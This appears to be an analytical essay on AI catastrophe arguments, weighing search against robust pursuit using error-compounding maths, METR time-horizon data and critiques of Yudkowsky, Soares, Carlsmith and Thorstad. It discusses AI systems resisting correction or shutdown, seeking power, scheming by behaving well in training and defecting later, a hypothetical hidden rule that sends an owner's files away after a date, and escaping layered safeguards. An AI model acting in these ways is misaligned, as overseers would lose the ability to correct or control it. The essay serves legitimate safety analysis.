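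Ngo and Yudkowsky roughly agreed that one could test for a shallow pattern by giving the system a problem slightly outside its training data and seeing whether it fails. Yudkowsky would have liked to say that a model could learn to multiply 27 by 18 without learning to find the area of a rectangle measuring 27 metres by 18, but he admitted that Codex, OpenAI's code-writing model, had shown the two skills to be very close. If people can't say in advance which problems lie outside a pattern, the test can identify a shallow pattern only after the system has failed.

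Ngo and Yudkowsky disagreed more directly about reasoning that aims to affect the world. Ngo argued that a scientist needs much less of it than a chief executive does. Yudkowsky replied that the amount matters less than the facilities a system needs to do any of it. He compared this to asking people in the 16th century for one mRNA vaccine, which is hardly more modest than asking for a hundred million, because even one would require facilities they didn't have. Ngo held that a system can have a little of this ability or a lot, perhaps depending on its training data. He imagined an agent that had learned to run experiments lasting hours or days but would forget what it was doing if left running for a month.

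Yudkowsky doubted that such a limit would hold. He recalled a language model that was trained on stretches of about 380 tokens (words or pieces of words) and could then handle 4,000. He would not have been surprised by a hundredfold extension after seeing a tenfold one, while Ngo would have been "a little surprised". They were much closer on this point than their talk of facilities and amounts suggests.

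Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, commented on the debate afterwards. He agreed with Yudkowsky that plans with very large effects require consequentialist reasoning, and that people will build systems that produce such plans. But he expected the heuristics inside AI systems to become gradually less shallow until they amounted to that kind of reasoning, and he read Yudkowsky as expecting a sharper change.

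Ngo and Yudkowsky may both be right about error correction. A system either has some way of noticing its mistakes or has none, which fits Yudkowsky's talk of facilities. But Ngo's talk of amounts also fits, because systems that can notice their mistakes may catch anywhere from one in a hundred to 99 in a hundred.

### How steady improvement can look like a jump

Suppose a task consists of many steps, and a system gets each one right with probability *p*, regardless of how the others went. If a single mistake ruins the task, the chance of completing *n* steps is *p*ⁿ, which falls to one half at

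*n* = ln 0.5 ÷ ln *p*

If a model has the same chance of getting each step right, independently of the others, and can't correct its mistakes, then at 99% accuracy per step it has a 50% chance of finishing a task of about 69 steps. At 99.9%, that rises to about 693 steps. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses this calculation to argue that gains in accuracy that look negligible on short tests can greatly lengthen the tasks a model can finish.

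The formula assumes that the system never recovers from a mistake. If a system with 99% accuracy repairs nine in ten of its mistakes before they do any damage, it ruins only one step in 1,000, so it also reaches about 693 steps. Repair has then done the work of a tenfold cut in the error rate. The last two columns below show the chance of finishing a 100-step task:

| Accuracy per step | Length at which success is 50%, without repair | 100 steps, without repair | 100 steps, repairing nine errors in ten |
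|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 7 steps | 0.003% | 37% |
| 95% | 14 steps | 0.6% | 61% |
| 99% | 69 steps | 37% | 90% |
| 99.9% | 693 steps | 90% | 99% |

On the 100-step task, models with 90% or 95% accuracy almost never succeed, while a model with 99% accuracy succeeds 37% of the time, though it differs only in making fewer mistakes. A model that stays at 90% accuracy but learns to repair its errors also goes from almost no success to 37%. This second model has gained a new mechanism, but testing on this task alone would not distinguish it from the first.

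*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei et al., 2022) called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't, so that it couldn't have been predicted by extrapolating from the smaller ones. On arithmetic problems, for example, versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero over a wide range of sizes and then did much better. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argued that the scoring had produced many of these jumps. An answer to a sum counts as correct only if every digit is right. For a five-digit answer, raising the accuracy per digit from 50% to 80% and then 95% raises the score from 3% to 33% and then 77%. With partial credit for nearly correct answers, the models' arithmetic improved smoothly with size.

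The smoother score is better for forecasting, but the jump still matters. A customer who needs a correct total can't use one with only four correct digits. Similarly, people trying to switch a machine off either succeed or fail, however gradually the machine's skills grew.

Some thresholds don't depend on the choice of score. The overcorrecting machine that steers towards a lamp homes in if each correction is less than twice the error, and swings further and further off if each is more than twice the error. Suppose it starts 2 degrees off course. After 20 corrections of 1.9 times the error, it is about a quarter of a degree off, but after 20 corrections of 2.1 times the error, it is more than 13 degrees off. A small, smooth change in one part therefore determines whether the machine ever reaches its target. Adler would call this a superficial difference in kind, and the compounding formula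 doesn't rule out something similar in AI systems.

### Mistakes that lead to more mistakes

Sinha and colleagues also tested whether language models stay equally accurate throughout a task. They gave each model a list of common five-letter words, each paired with a number between −99 and 99. On every turn they named one word, and the model had to add that word's number to a running total. The task required no planning or outside knowledge.

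The models had to answer immediately, without writing out any reasoning. All but the smallest were almost perfect on the first turn, and larger models stayed accurate for more turns. But even the best, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. At a constant accuracy, this would mean at most about 95.5% per turn, well below its accuracy on the first turn. So the models became less accurate as they went along.

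The models' earlier mistakes were part of the cause. The researchers replaced the models' previous answers with histories containing a chosen share of errors, and found that the more errors a history contained, the worse the models did on turn 100. Very large models, with over 200 billion parameters (adjustable numbers), were almost perfect after a long history without errors, but errors in the history still made them worse. Sinha and colleagues suggest that this comes from training models to produce the most likely continuation of a text, since a text full of mistakes is likely to continue with more. Unlike a thermostat, which reduces deviations, these models added to them, and making the models bigger did not change that.

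Letting Qwen3 models reason before answering stopped earlier mistakes from leading to more mistakes. They were about as accurate on turn 100 after an entirely wrong history as after a correct one. This does not show that the models repaired their mistakes. The score for each turn covers only the step from one total to the next, and the score for a whole run treats any mistake as final, so neither measures recovery. The reasoning models may have been ignoring their earlier answers instead of correcting them, since their written reasoning did not refer to those answers, and deleting the history also helped models that don't reason first.

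Reasoning first also greatly increased how many numbers a model could add in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy. Without it, even the largest models tested could add no more than about six. With it, Gemini 2.5 Pro could add 120 and GPT-5 could add 2,176. If accuracy per number is constant, these lengths correspond to per-number accuracies of about 99.81% and 99.99%, so a difference of less than 0.2 percentage points accounts for an 18-fold difference in length.

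These results give some support to both sides. Larger models improved steadily, as Ngo and Shah would expect. The jump from six numbers to hundreds came with a new way of working, which is closer to Yudkowsky's idea of a facility that a system either has or lacks. But a model with this facility can use it for a short or a long time. The experiment is very simple, and Sinha and colleagues note that doing well on it is necessary but not sufficient for long real-world tasks.

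### Do agents fail at a constant rate?

Evidence on more realistic tasks comes mainly from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. METR has people and AI agents attempt the same tasks, mostly in software engineering, and records how long each task takes a person. An agent's *time horizon* is how long a person takes to do tasks that the agent has a 50% chance of completing.

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, found that a simple model fits METR's results. In this model, an agent has the same chance of failing for every minute that a person would need for the task. Its success rate therefore has a half-life. An agent that completes half of all one-hour tasks will complete a quarter of two-hour tasks. The model predicts 80% success on tasks about a third as long as the agent's time horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with a horizon of 59 minutes, that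 would be 19 minutes, and METR's estimate was 15. For 99% success, the tasks would have to be under a minute long.

Ord took the constant failure rate as indirect evidence that long tasks are made up of smaller ones, that failing any of these fails the whole task, and that agents are not very good at recovering from earlier mistakes. If an agent could fix its earlier mistakes, its success rate would fall more slowly as tasks got longer. People's success rate does seem to fall more slowly. In METR's data, they succeeded on about half of the tasks that take an hour and a half. At a constant failure rate, they would have succeeded on about 0.4% of 12-hour tasks, which are eight half-lives long, but they succeeded on more than 20%. Ord suggested that people might be better at correcting their mistakes, but also that the figures might combine people of different abilities.

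However, a system can recover from many of its mistakes and still fail at a constant rate. The system above that repairs nine in ten of its mistakes fails a tenth as often as it would without repair, but its success falls with task length exactly as it would for a system with 99.9% accuracy and no repair. We can detect recovery from the shape of the curve only if repairs become more or less likely as a task goes on, or if an agent can undo old failures later. Random crashes in the software around an agent would also produce a constant failure rate, which would be unrelated to the agent's own abilities.

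In February 2026, Ord gave up the constant rate. Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, relies on an analysis by Gus Hamilton that used a more flexible curve, the Weibull distribution:

chance of success = exp(−(*t* ÷ *s*)^*k*)

Here *t* is the length of the task, *s* sets the overall scale, and *k* determines how the failure rate changes as the task goes on. The rate is constant if *k* is 1, falls if *k* is below 1, and rises if *k* is above 1. Hamilton's estimates of *k* were about 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for people. An agent that completes half of all one-hour tasks would complete 25% of two-hour tasks if *k* were 1, 35% if *k* were 0.6, and 41% if *k* were 0.37.

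As models improved over the years, they failed less often at every stage, but *k*, which describes the pattern of their failures, hardly changed. This is weak evidence against the idea that recent models crossed a threshold and began to recover the way people do, though it doesn't rule out repair that leaves the pattern unchanged.

### Easy tasks, hard tasks and repeated runs

Ord had already pointed out in a 2025 footnote that a falling failure rate might be an illusion. Suppose that half of the tasks of every length are easy, with a half-life of four hours, and half are hard, with a half-life of 30 minutes. The agent's failure rate never changes within a task, but its average success is 55% on one-hour tasks, 38% on two-hour tasks and 25% on four-hour tasks. A single constant failure rate that gave 55% at one hour would give 30% at two hours and 9% at four. The agent appears to become more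 reliable as a task goes on because nearly all its successes on long tasks are on easy ones.

Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that no curve of the kind METR or Hamilton fitted, however precisely measured, can rule out a failure rate that *rises* within each task. Running an agent on the same task several times can help. If the failure rate is constant, the agent is exactly as likely to complete a one-hour task twice in a row as a two-hour task once. In the example, the agent completes both one-hour runs 38% of the time, as often as it completes a single two-hour task, so the test correctly finds a constant rate. If the rate fell during a task, the agent would be less likely to fail in the second hour than in the first, so it would complete the two-hour task more often than it completed both one-hour runs.

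Zhao applied this test to METR's data and found no clear evidence of a falling rate for any model. The five strongest models in the older of two data sets, including GPT-5, showed some evidence of a rising rate. In the newer data set, the result depended on how METR had obtained the human times. When the test included only tasks that people had completed while being timed, none of the ten strongest models showed a clear rise.

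The test relies on assumptions that the data can't confirm. It assumes that repeated runs are independent and that the mix of easy and hard tasks is the same at every length. Most importantly for this dispute, it assumes that a four-hour task resembles a one-hour task that continues for three more hours. If long tasks are harder in some other way, an apparent rise might have nothing to do with what happens during a task. Zhao proposes running agents repeatedly on the same task cut off at several lengths, and inserting errors on purpose, which would show directly whether agents recover from mistakes or make more of them. Until someone does this on realistic tasks, METR's curves provide little evidence for or against recovery, and Ord's inference from a constant rate is weaker than it first appeared.

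### Time horizons since 2022

*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) lists METR's time horizon estimates for a series of models. GPT-3.5, which powered the original ChatGPT in 2022, had a time horizon of about 30 seconds. GPT-4 reached 4 minutes in March 2023, o1 reached 40 minutes in December 2024, GPT-5 reached 3 hours in August 2025, and Claude Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours in February 2026. The time horizon doubled more than ten times over this period, and the points lie close to a straight line on a logarithmic scale.

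The last point, for Opus 4.6, was above the line. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, predicted in January 2026 that the longest horizon would be about 24 hours by the end of the year. Only weeks later, she called that forecast much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). But the 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, and its lower end is barely above the estimate of about five hours for the previous version. The interval was wide because METR had too few tasks that the model could not do, a shortage METR (2026) had acknowledged in January, before the model came out. The apparent jump could therefore have been real or noise.

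The unit of measurement can also make steady improvement look sudden. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) estimates how difficult METR's tasks are for AI systems and compares this with how long they take people. Difficulty for AI hardly increases between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold gains. A model that improved at a steady pace would seem to improve suddenly as it crossed the 2-to-30-minute range. Much of the gain from GPT-4 to o1 lies within that range.

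*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's newest update, from November 2026, tests models on much longer and more open-ended tasks and on work that requires judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities are still improving exponentially, but models are weaker at judgement than at coding. When METR asked models to design new tests for AI systems, its staff found none of the tests useful. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR's own guide to the measure, reports similar exponential trends in other fields, but at very different absolute levels. If there is a threshold for robust pursuit, models may therefore cross it years earlier in some kinds of work than in others.

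These records also help assess a forecast by the machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt. His February 2023 essay *Emergent Deception and Emergent Optimization* described optimization as choosing among a wide range of actions for their long-term consequences. He expected it to emerge in language models because abilities that help with training tend to appear even if earlier models show little sign of them, and because complex heuristics tend to displace simple ones as models grow. The horizon has since risen about 180-fold from GPT-4's four minutes, which fits his expectation that models would become able to do tasks that need many coordinated steps. But a horizon measures only whether an agent finishes its task, not whether planning has displaced simpler heuristics inside the model or whether the model would keep to a goal that someone tried to obstruct. Tests of agents' coherence and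 goal drift are more informative about that.

A smooth trend can still leave people little time to react. In the 2021 debate, Yudkowsky guessed that fewer than five years would pass between roughly human-level AI and AI that could destroy the world if someone turned it up. Ten doublings took a little over three years, with no clear break in the trend. Shah is more optimistic, partly because of safety measures that don't solve the problem but raise the level of intelligence at which it becomes fatal. Rapid progress shortens the extra time each measure provides.

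Measuring how often systems repair their mistakes would give an earlier warning than waiting for them to finish long tasks. If the system with 99% accuracy per step learns to repair half of its mistakes, the task length at which it succeeds half the time only doubles, from 69 steps to about 138, and it still finishes fewer than 1% of 1,000-step tasks. Going from repairing 90% of mistakes to repairing 99% multiplies that length by ten and raises its success on 1,000-step tasks from 37% to 90%. By inserting errors on purpose, testers could easily detect the ability to recover long before it made much difference to the results.

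## Which sense each catastrophe argument needs

Testing whether an AI system repairs errors deliberately put into its work would give early warning of some catastrophes but not others. Several arguments for catastrophe concern a system that gets back on target whenever people push it off. Others require only a very good search, and one doesn't require any single system to be remarkably capable.

### A premise about search and a conclusion about pursuit

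A careless statement of the danger might go like this:

1. Future AI systems will optimize far more powerfully than people do.
2. Anything that optimizes powerfully for an outcome overcomes the obstacles to it.
3. People who try to correct an AI system or switch it off are obstacles.
4. So future AI systems will overcome people who try to correct them or switch them off.

Premise 1 is easy to believe if "optimize" means search, since chess programs already find better moves than any person. Premise 2 is nearly true by definition if "optimize" means robust pursuit. But the conclusion follows only if the word means the same thing in both premises, and with either meaning one premise loses its support. If it means search, premise 2 is false of the footbridge program, which would find a lighter design if it compared more of them but would do nothing if the council cancelled the bridge. If it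 means robust pursuit, premise 1 is a forecast that still needs an argument. Grace similarly objects that the kind of goal-directedness customers will pay for may not be the kind that implies a zealous drive to control everything.

One way to repair the argument is to add a premise that strong enough search causes robust pursuit under stated conditions. Soares, for example, argues that the best plan for a hard target may be to start a system that pursues it. The conclusion can then be no more certain than the added premise. Someone who is 90% sure that strong search is coming, and 40% sure that it would cause robust pursuit, should be 36% sure that both will happen.

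The other repair is to keep the premise about search and draw a narrower conclusion, for example that strong search will find options that score extremely well but that people would regret using. That may be bad enough, depending on what else is true.

### Three prisoners

A thought experiment about three prisoners, from an online discussion among AI safety researchers, shows why the difference matters for designing safeguards. Carol reads, works and talks to her friends, and would leave only if she came across an open door. Alice thinks only about escape. Bob lives like Carol for 23 hours a day, but he spends a total of half an hour, in scattered moments, watching the guards and another half hour before bed thinking hard about how to get out.

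The prison has five layers of security, each 90% reliable. If they fail independently, the chance that all five fail together is 0.1⁵, or one in 100,000, so the prison holds Carol with 99.999% probability. Bob, however, can look for a single event that makes every layer fail at once. Suppose a power cut unlocks all the doors for ten minutes each year. If Carol tries the doors at one random moment in the year, her chance of hitting those ten minutes is about one in 52,560, whereas Bob has worked out when the power cut comes and is waiting at the door.

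Bob spends 96% of his time just as Carol does, yet he needs a more secure prison than she does. Alice will probably find a good plan sooner than Bob, but that is only a difference in degree. So layered safeguards can fail even if an AI system isn't devoted to one target all the time. One participant in the discussion replied that the distinction between Alice and Bob still matters when choosing a remedy, since a method that looks for a single overriding goal inside a neural network might not work on a system like Bob.

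Search power alone is not enough to escape the prison. If Carol became the best chess player in the world, the five layers would hold her as well as before, but if Bob became better at finding plans, they would be less likely to hold him. More search power makes a system more dangerous if it pursues a dangerous target, but adds little danger if it pursues nothing, unless somebody acts on what it finds.

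### People carry out a plan they cannot check

The simplest argument for catastrophe concerns exactly that case:

1. People ask an AI system for a plan to do something hard in the real world. (Neither sense.)
2. The system finds a plan that scores very highly by its criterion but is harmful. (Search.)
3. The people can't tell that it is harmful, and carry it out. (Neither sense.)
4. By the time they try to stop the harm, it is either complete or able to continue in spite of them. (Speed, or robust pursuit within the plan.)

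The argument that most plans for curing cancer would acquire resources in harmful ways is an argument for premise 2. In *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?*, Wentworth adds that the problem lies in the "raw difficulty of the search", and that people wrongly locate it in the AI that acts. This is right about finding the plan, but a harmful plan also has to work when it is carried out.

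Suppose a plan has 12 monthly steps, and each month the people carrying it out have a 30% chance of noticing that something is wrong and stopping. The plan has a 0.7¹², or about 1.4%, chance of reaching the end. A plan has a 70% chance if it does all its harm in the first month, or if that month is enough to set up a system that can cope with being found out. A search that ranks plans by their chance of completion, using a model that includes the people, will therefore favour plans that are fast, hard to see through or able to react, even if nobody asked for evasion.

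A planner could instead give people one step at a time and wait for their report. The people then supply the feedback the planner lacks, and they can stop after any step. The online discussion *Why are we sure that AI will want something* mentions two drawbacks. People are slow, which makes the arrangement less effective, and someone who sees only the next step will find it harder to judge where the whole plan is heading.

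### A system gathers power and resists correction

The most influential argument starts from the observation that power is useful for almost any goal. Steve Omohundro and Nick Bostrom developed it in 2008 and 2012. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, broke it into six premises about what will happen by 2070, each of which assumes the ones before it:

| Premise | What it needs |
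|---|---|
| People can build AI systems that beat the best humans at tasks that bring power, that make and carry out plans, and that understand what power would do for them | Search through plans for the real world, and some pursuit |
| There are strong incentives to build and deploy such systems | Neither sense |
| Systems that never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that sometimes do but still look attractive | Robust pursuit |
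| Some deployed systems seek power in ways that cause over $1 trillion of damage | Robust pursuit |
| The power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | Robust pursuit of a lasting target, and enough ability to win |
| This is an existential catastrophe | Neither sense |

Carlsmith put the probability of all six at about 5%, and raised it to more than 10% a year later. He also explains why robust pursuit matters. The damage from a plane crash or a reactor meltdown is passive, and although nuclear contamination is hard to clean up, it doesn't actively resist cleanup. An AI system that doesn't seek power can cause great harm, but only with the power it already has, and it won't resist people's attempts to stop it.

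The target also has to last, because power that takes a week to gather is no use to a system that drops its target after an hour. *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things* (Soares, 2023) argues that being good at long tasks and behaving as if one wants things are "more-or-less the same fact", because obstacles keep arising and a system has to keep returning to its target to succeed. A person who tries to shut the system down is then one more obstacle. Critics replied that agents built on language models already return to a target after a setback, but that the target comes from a prompt, so anyone who can change the prompt can change the target. A defender of Soares answered that such an agent does want things, and that whether people can see and control what it wants is a separate question. That seems right, but the power-seeking argument depends on the answer to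 that separate question.

### Thorstad's objection

Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, objects that writers run together three claims of increasing strength:

- *Goal Realization*: some things, such as power, would raise the chance of achieving a wide range of goals.
- *Goal Pursuit*: a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those things.
- *Catastrophic Goal Pursuit*: they would be likely to pursue them so far that success would permanently disempower humanity.

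Goal Realization is a claim about which plans would work, so a search could confirm it without pursuing anything. Only Catastrophic Goal Pursuit supports the conclusion, and inferring it from Goal Realization repeats the faulty inference from search to pursuit in a more careful form. Money, for example, would help Thorstad achieve many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the rule of law and other people's welfare.

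Several mathematical theorems are supposed to help with that step. Thorstad examines one by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Soares, in which the universe consists of regions full of bits. Each bit is a 1 (unspent), a 0 (spent) or an X (disordered). An agent gains a unit of energy by turning a 1 into an X, and can use a unit to turn a 0 into a 1. Each 1 adds its region's weight to the agent's score. Suppose people live in a region with ten 1s and a weight of 1, and another region has ten 0s and a weight of 2. The agent will turn all ten 1s in the people's region into Xs, losing 10 points, and use the energy to turn the other region's 0s into 1s, gaining 20.

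If the humans' region had a weight of 3, burning its bits would lose the agent 30 points, so the agent would leave them alone. The theorem takes the weights as given, and Thorstad sees no reason to expect designers to choose a low weight for the region where they live. A later theorem by Alexander Turner and colleagues does not depend on particular weights. It shows that under most ways of shuffling rewards among outcomes, an agent does best by keeping its options open, which includes not being shut down. This is a much weaker result than showing that the agent would disempower humanity.

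Thorstad also objects that the theorems describe agents clever enough to defeat humanity but too simple to understand why they shouldn't, and that easy technical fixes might remove the threat. He suggests, for example, that the agent estimate how likely people are to judge an action non-catastrophic, and ignore the action if the estimate is below a threshold. Strong search makes this filter less reliable. If the estimate is wrongly above the threshold for one catastrophic action in 10,000, an agent that considers a million catastrophic actions will let about 100 through.

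The best reply to the objection as a whole doesn't use the theorems. Carlsmith's six premises avoid relying on agents that maximize a score, and Soares's argument starts from the tasks people will want done, so it needs no claim about most possible agents. If long tasks in a surprising world can't be done without persistence, developers will build persistent systems on purpose. This is a reasonable causal argument for Goal Pursuit, but it gives weaker support to Catastrophic Goal Pursuit. As a reviewer of Soares's post pointed out, an AI could want both to finish a long task and to act with integrity, and integrity could take priority whenever the two conflict, as in Thorstad's bank example.

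### A system behaves well in training and defects later

If developers tested for such integrity, a system with a target of its own might have a reason to fake it. People usually call this scheming:

1. Training searches through possible settings of a system and finds some that produce good behaviour. (Search, by the training process.)
2. The resulting system has a target its developers did not intend, and the target stays the same when training ends. (Robust pursuit of a lasting target.)
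3. The system works out that behaving well for now will serve that target. (Search, by the system itself.)
4. When it gets an opportunity, it takes it and overcomes the people who respond. (Robust pursuit.)

The target has to persist when the setting changes, but the system doesn't need a continuous memory. Many copies that each start afresh could act on the same target, provided each can recognise when the opportunity has come.

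A system can also defect without robust pursuit. It might contain a fixed rule to send its owner's files to a certain address after a certain date. It would behave perfectly until then, and no search through its past behaviour would reveal the rule. But if someone blocked the address, the rule would fail, because the system would not look for another way to send the files. A fixed rule could do serious damage, but an argument for a catastrophe that continues after people respond needs premise 4.

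A system can behave differently in new circumstances without scheming or planning to mislead anyone. Soares gives the example of birth control. Evolution favoured people whose wants led to children, but when contraception became available, many of them turned out to have wanted other things. They had not been pretending earlier. Testers have a much better chance of catching a system of this kind than a schemer. If it misbehaves in one unusual situation in 1,000, then the probability that 5,000 independent tests will expose it is 1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰⁰, or about 99.3%, whereas a schemer that recognises every test will pass them all.

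### A proxy is pushed until it parts from what people wanted

Harm can also come from a search that works exactly as designed, with no hidden target:

1. People can't measure what they really want, so they score options by a proxy. (Neither sense.)
2. A strong search finds an option with an extremely high score. (Search.)
3. At such scores, the proxy no longer goes along with what people wanted. (Search.)
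4. The damage grows into a catastrophe before anyone corrects it. (A separate step.)

Suppose the footbridge program has a bug that makes one design in 10,000 look strong when it is flimsy, and that the flimsy designs are lighter than all the sound ones. If the program compares ten designs, there is a 0.1% chance that one of them is flimsy. If it compares a million, about 100 will be flimsy, and the program will almost certainly print one of them. More search makes a flimsy result more likely without adding any pursuit. The next section covers experiments on over-optimization, which test for the same pattern in AI systems.

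How far a proxy diverges from the real goal depends on how the system uses the proxy. Grace doubts Yudkowsky's old claim that human value is fragile, meaning that leaving out one component, such as a dislike of boredom, would ruin the future. Leaving out the nose would also ruin a face, but image generators trained on many faces rarely do so. This is good evidence that trained systems make small errors on typical cases, but weaker evidence about search, because generating a typical face is like printing a typical bridge, which the bug would seldom affect. Carlsmith makes a similar contrast in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* (2025). Recognising cats in unfamiliar photographs takes a less accurate concept of a cat than creating the most cat-like image possible, because only the second task involves a search that tends to find the concept's errors.

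None of this shows that a flimsy bridge would lead to a catastrophe, because engineers can close the bridge and fix the program, which won't resist. A catastrophe could still follow if the first failure were enormous, or if people built thousands of flimsy bridges before the first one fell. Otherwise, the argument works only if the system protects its high score from the engineers, and that requires the premises of the power-seeking argument, including robust pursuit.

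### Control slips away through many systems

Repeated small failures are also the starting point of an argument that needs no dangerous individual system. Paul Christiano's essay *What Failure Looks Like* (2019) describes in its first half a society that gets better and better at achieving what it can measure, and gradually loses the ability to steer towards anything else. Kulveit and colleagues, in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), argue that economies, governments and cultures have served people partly because they needed people to run them, and that AI could remove the need. The common argument is roughly this:

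1. AI systems take over more and more work and decisions. (Neither sense.)
2. Each system does well by its owner's measure, such as profit. (Search at most.)
3. Owners who keep people in charge fall behind those who don't. (Neither sense.)
4. Eventually people can't change course, even if most of them want to. (No single robust pursuer.)

Suppose half of an industry's output comes from firms in which people review every decision that an AI makes. The other firms skip the review, and each year their output grows 5% relative to the careful firms' output. After 50 years, the careful firms' share will have fallen from 50% to about 8%. If a government pushed it back up to half and then stopped intervening, it would fall to about 8% again over the next 50 years. The industry returns to the same outcome after a disturbance, so it might count as an optimizing system under Flint's definition, although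 nobody in it aims to remove people from decisions.

To show how the argument from goal-directed AI could fail, Grace describes a world in which some AI systems trade shares, others direct traffic, and one tries to make Walmart profitable, all without any apparent desire to reshape the universe. People could still slowly lose control in that world. Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You*, a magazine review of a book by Yudkowsky and Soares, argues that markets and societies would hold even a superintelligent AI in check because they react to whatever it does. That may be a good point against a single ambitious system, but in the argument about gradual loss of control, the market's own reaction pushes people out. Better containment would not help either, since switching off one AI system would only send its work to another.

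### Steering in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2025), the book under review, combines premises from several of these arguments. It defines intelligence as predicting the world and steering it, and its online supplement explains the difference in *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*. Good predictors tend to agree because there is only one world to predict, but good steerers can pursue opposing goals, as when two equally skilled generals fight on opposite sides. So making an AI more capable tends to improve its predictions but does nothing to improve its goals.

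The supplement's example of steering is Stockfish, a chess program that reaches checkmate whatever its human opponent does, "short of turning Stockfish off". The exception is important because Stockfish's pursuit of checkmate is robust only to moves on the board. It does nothing to stop someone from switching it off.

The reviewer in Reason objects that if intelligence includes steering by definition, the book has built its conclusion into its premises. An economist can understand markets without directing them, and steering also needs feedback, memory, a means of acting and persistent goals. The supplement partly answers this by arguing that very good prediction itself requires steering. Predicting the physical world better may require running an experiment, discovering halfway through that it needs stronger magnets, and changing course. The reviewer replies that a weather model still doesn't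 control the weather, even if it runs experiments.

The reviewer is right about the weather, but Yudkowsky and Soares don't rest their case on the definition of "wanting". They also argue for a causal link between wanting and success at hard tasks. *Resources for Chapter 3* explains that by "wanting" they mean robust pursuit, whether or not the AI has anything like human feelings. *How could a machine end up with its own priorities?*, another page of the supplement, asks which tasks an AI could do without wanting in this sense. They allow that some simple drug discoveries might be enough for Alzheimer's disease. Cancer seems to them more likely to need a persistent and strategic AI, and curing ageing more likely still. *The Road to Wanting* gives the evolutionary version, in which animals that could get past a wider range of obstacles left more offspring. The book's argument is therefore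 not the faulty one, but it is only as strong as the evidence for this causal link.

From there, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that the target will be wrong. Carlsmith summarises this part of the book as follows:

1. AI systems built with anything like current techniques will have a tangle of strange drives that happened to earn high rewards in training.
2. What such systems want most is a world that people would consider almost worthless.
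3. Superintelligent systems will be able to take over the world and get what they want most.
4. So if people build them, the result will be a world that people would consider almost worthless.

Carlsmith thinks premise 1 is plausible, though training on human writing may give AI systems more human-like concepts than the book suggests. His main criticism is that premise 2 matters only for a system that pursues some long-term outcome of its own. Developers could instead aim for a *corrigible* system, one that follows instructions, lets people correct it and refuses to seize power. Such a system might still work towards a distant outcome, but only because someone instructed it to.

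The book's case that AI systems will have long-term aims of their own rests partly on their having a great many drives, at least one of which is likely to be open-ended, meaning that more resources would always satisfy it a little better. If a system has 30 drives and each independently has a 5% chance of being open-ended, there is a 79% chance that at least one is. Carlsmith replies that the book doesn't show that systems will have so many drives, and that one open-ended drive needn't determine what a system does. The system may also have what he calls *inhibition*, a dislike of the idea of seizing power, or it may fear the consequences of failing.

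For example, suppose that seizing power is worth 10 points to a system if it succeeds, that a failed attempt costs 50, and that its inhibition costs 2 either way. With a chance of success *p*, the attempt is worthwhile only if

10*p* − 50(1 − *p*) − 2 > 0

so *p* has to be above 87%. If success were certain, the system would go ahead even if power were worth only 3 points. Carlsmith thinks the book assumes something close to certainty, and that this may be wrong for the AI systems of middling ability that could help people make later ones safe.

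Carlsmith also asks how accurate the inhibition has to be. One AI might care about honesty and another about "schmonesty", a slightly different concept that led to the same behaviour in training. The two would disagree about some strange cases, but it doesn't follow that the second AI would lie to take over the world. Writers have argued that slightly wrong values, pursued hard enough, would ruin the future. He has not seen a comparable argument that slightly wrong scruples would fail to restrain an AI in the situations that matter.

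The best reply from Yudkowsky and Soares, which Carlsmith quotes, is that present systems only occasionally meet situations radically unlike their training, but a superintelligent one would meet them constantly because it would have so many more options. *Foom and Doom 2* adds that scruples may not constrain a system that has other goals. It compares such scruples to a person's disgust at picking up insects. The person may be quite happy to find someone or build something else to do it, and might choose to get rid of the disgust if it became a nuisance.

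Carlsmith grants that a determined system might find a route to power that its scruples don't cover. If its scruples rule out each route with 99% probability, independently of the others, the chance that they rule out every route is about 90% with ten routes but only 0.004% with 1,000. He answers that developers could make a system more intelligent while it has no way to seize power, then train and test it at that level before giving it any dangerous options. This is a good answer as long as people know what the options are. A system that searches much better than its testers would find routes they had not thought of, so they could not close those routes or test how it behaves when one is open.

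## Evidence from game engines, theorem provers and sampling

A system that searches better than its testers may find routes they missed, but it won't necessarily recover better when something blocks its route. An experimenter can test this by independently varying how hard the system searches and how far conditions depart from normal. If searching harder lets the system reach its target under a wider range of perturbations, search is making it more robust.

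Suppose the program that tests heating schedules in a simulated house compares 100 schedules and keeps the real house warm on 80% of nights when the forecast is right and 20% of nights when it is wrong. The experimenter then lets it compare a million. If strong enough search is enough to steer the world, both figures should rise, perhaps to 95% and 70%. If robust pursuit is a separate property, the first may rise to 95% while the second stays near 20% until someone gives the program a thermometer.

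Neither prediction is quite that sharp. Yudkowsky's claim is about very strong search through plans for the real world, so a flat result for a narrow search would count only slightly against it. People who think the properties are separate can accept a small rise, since a better schedule may leave more margin for error.

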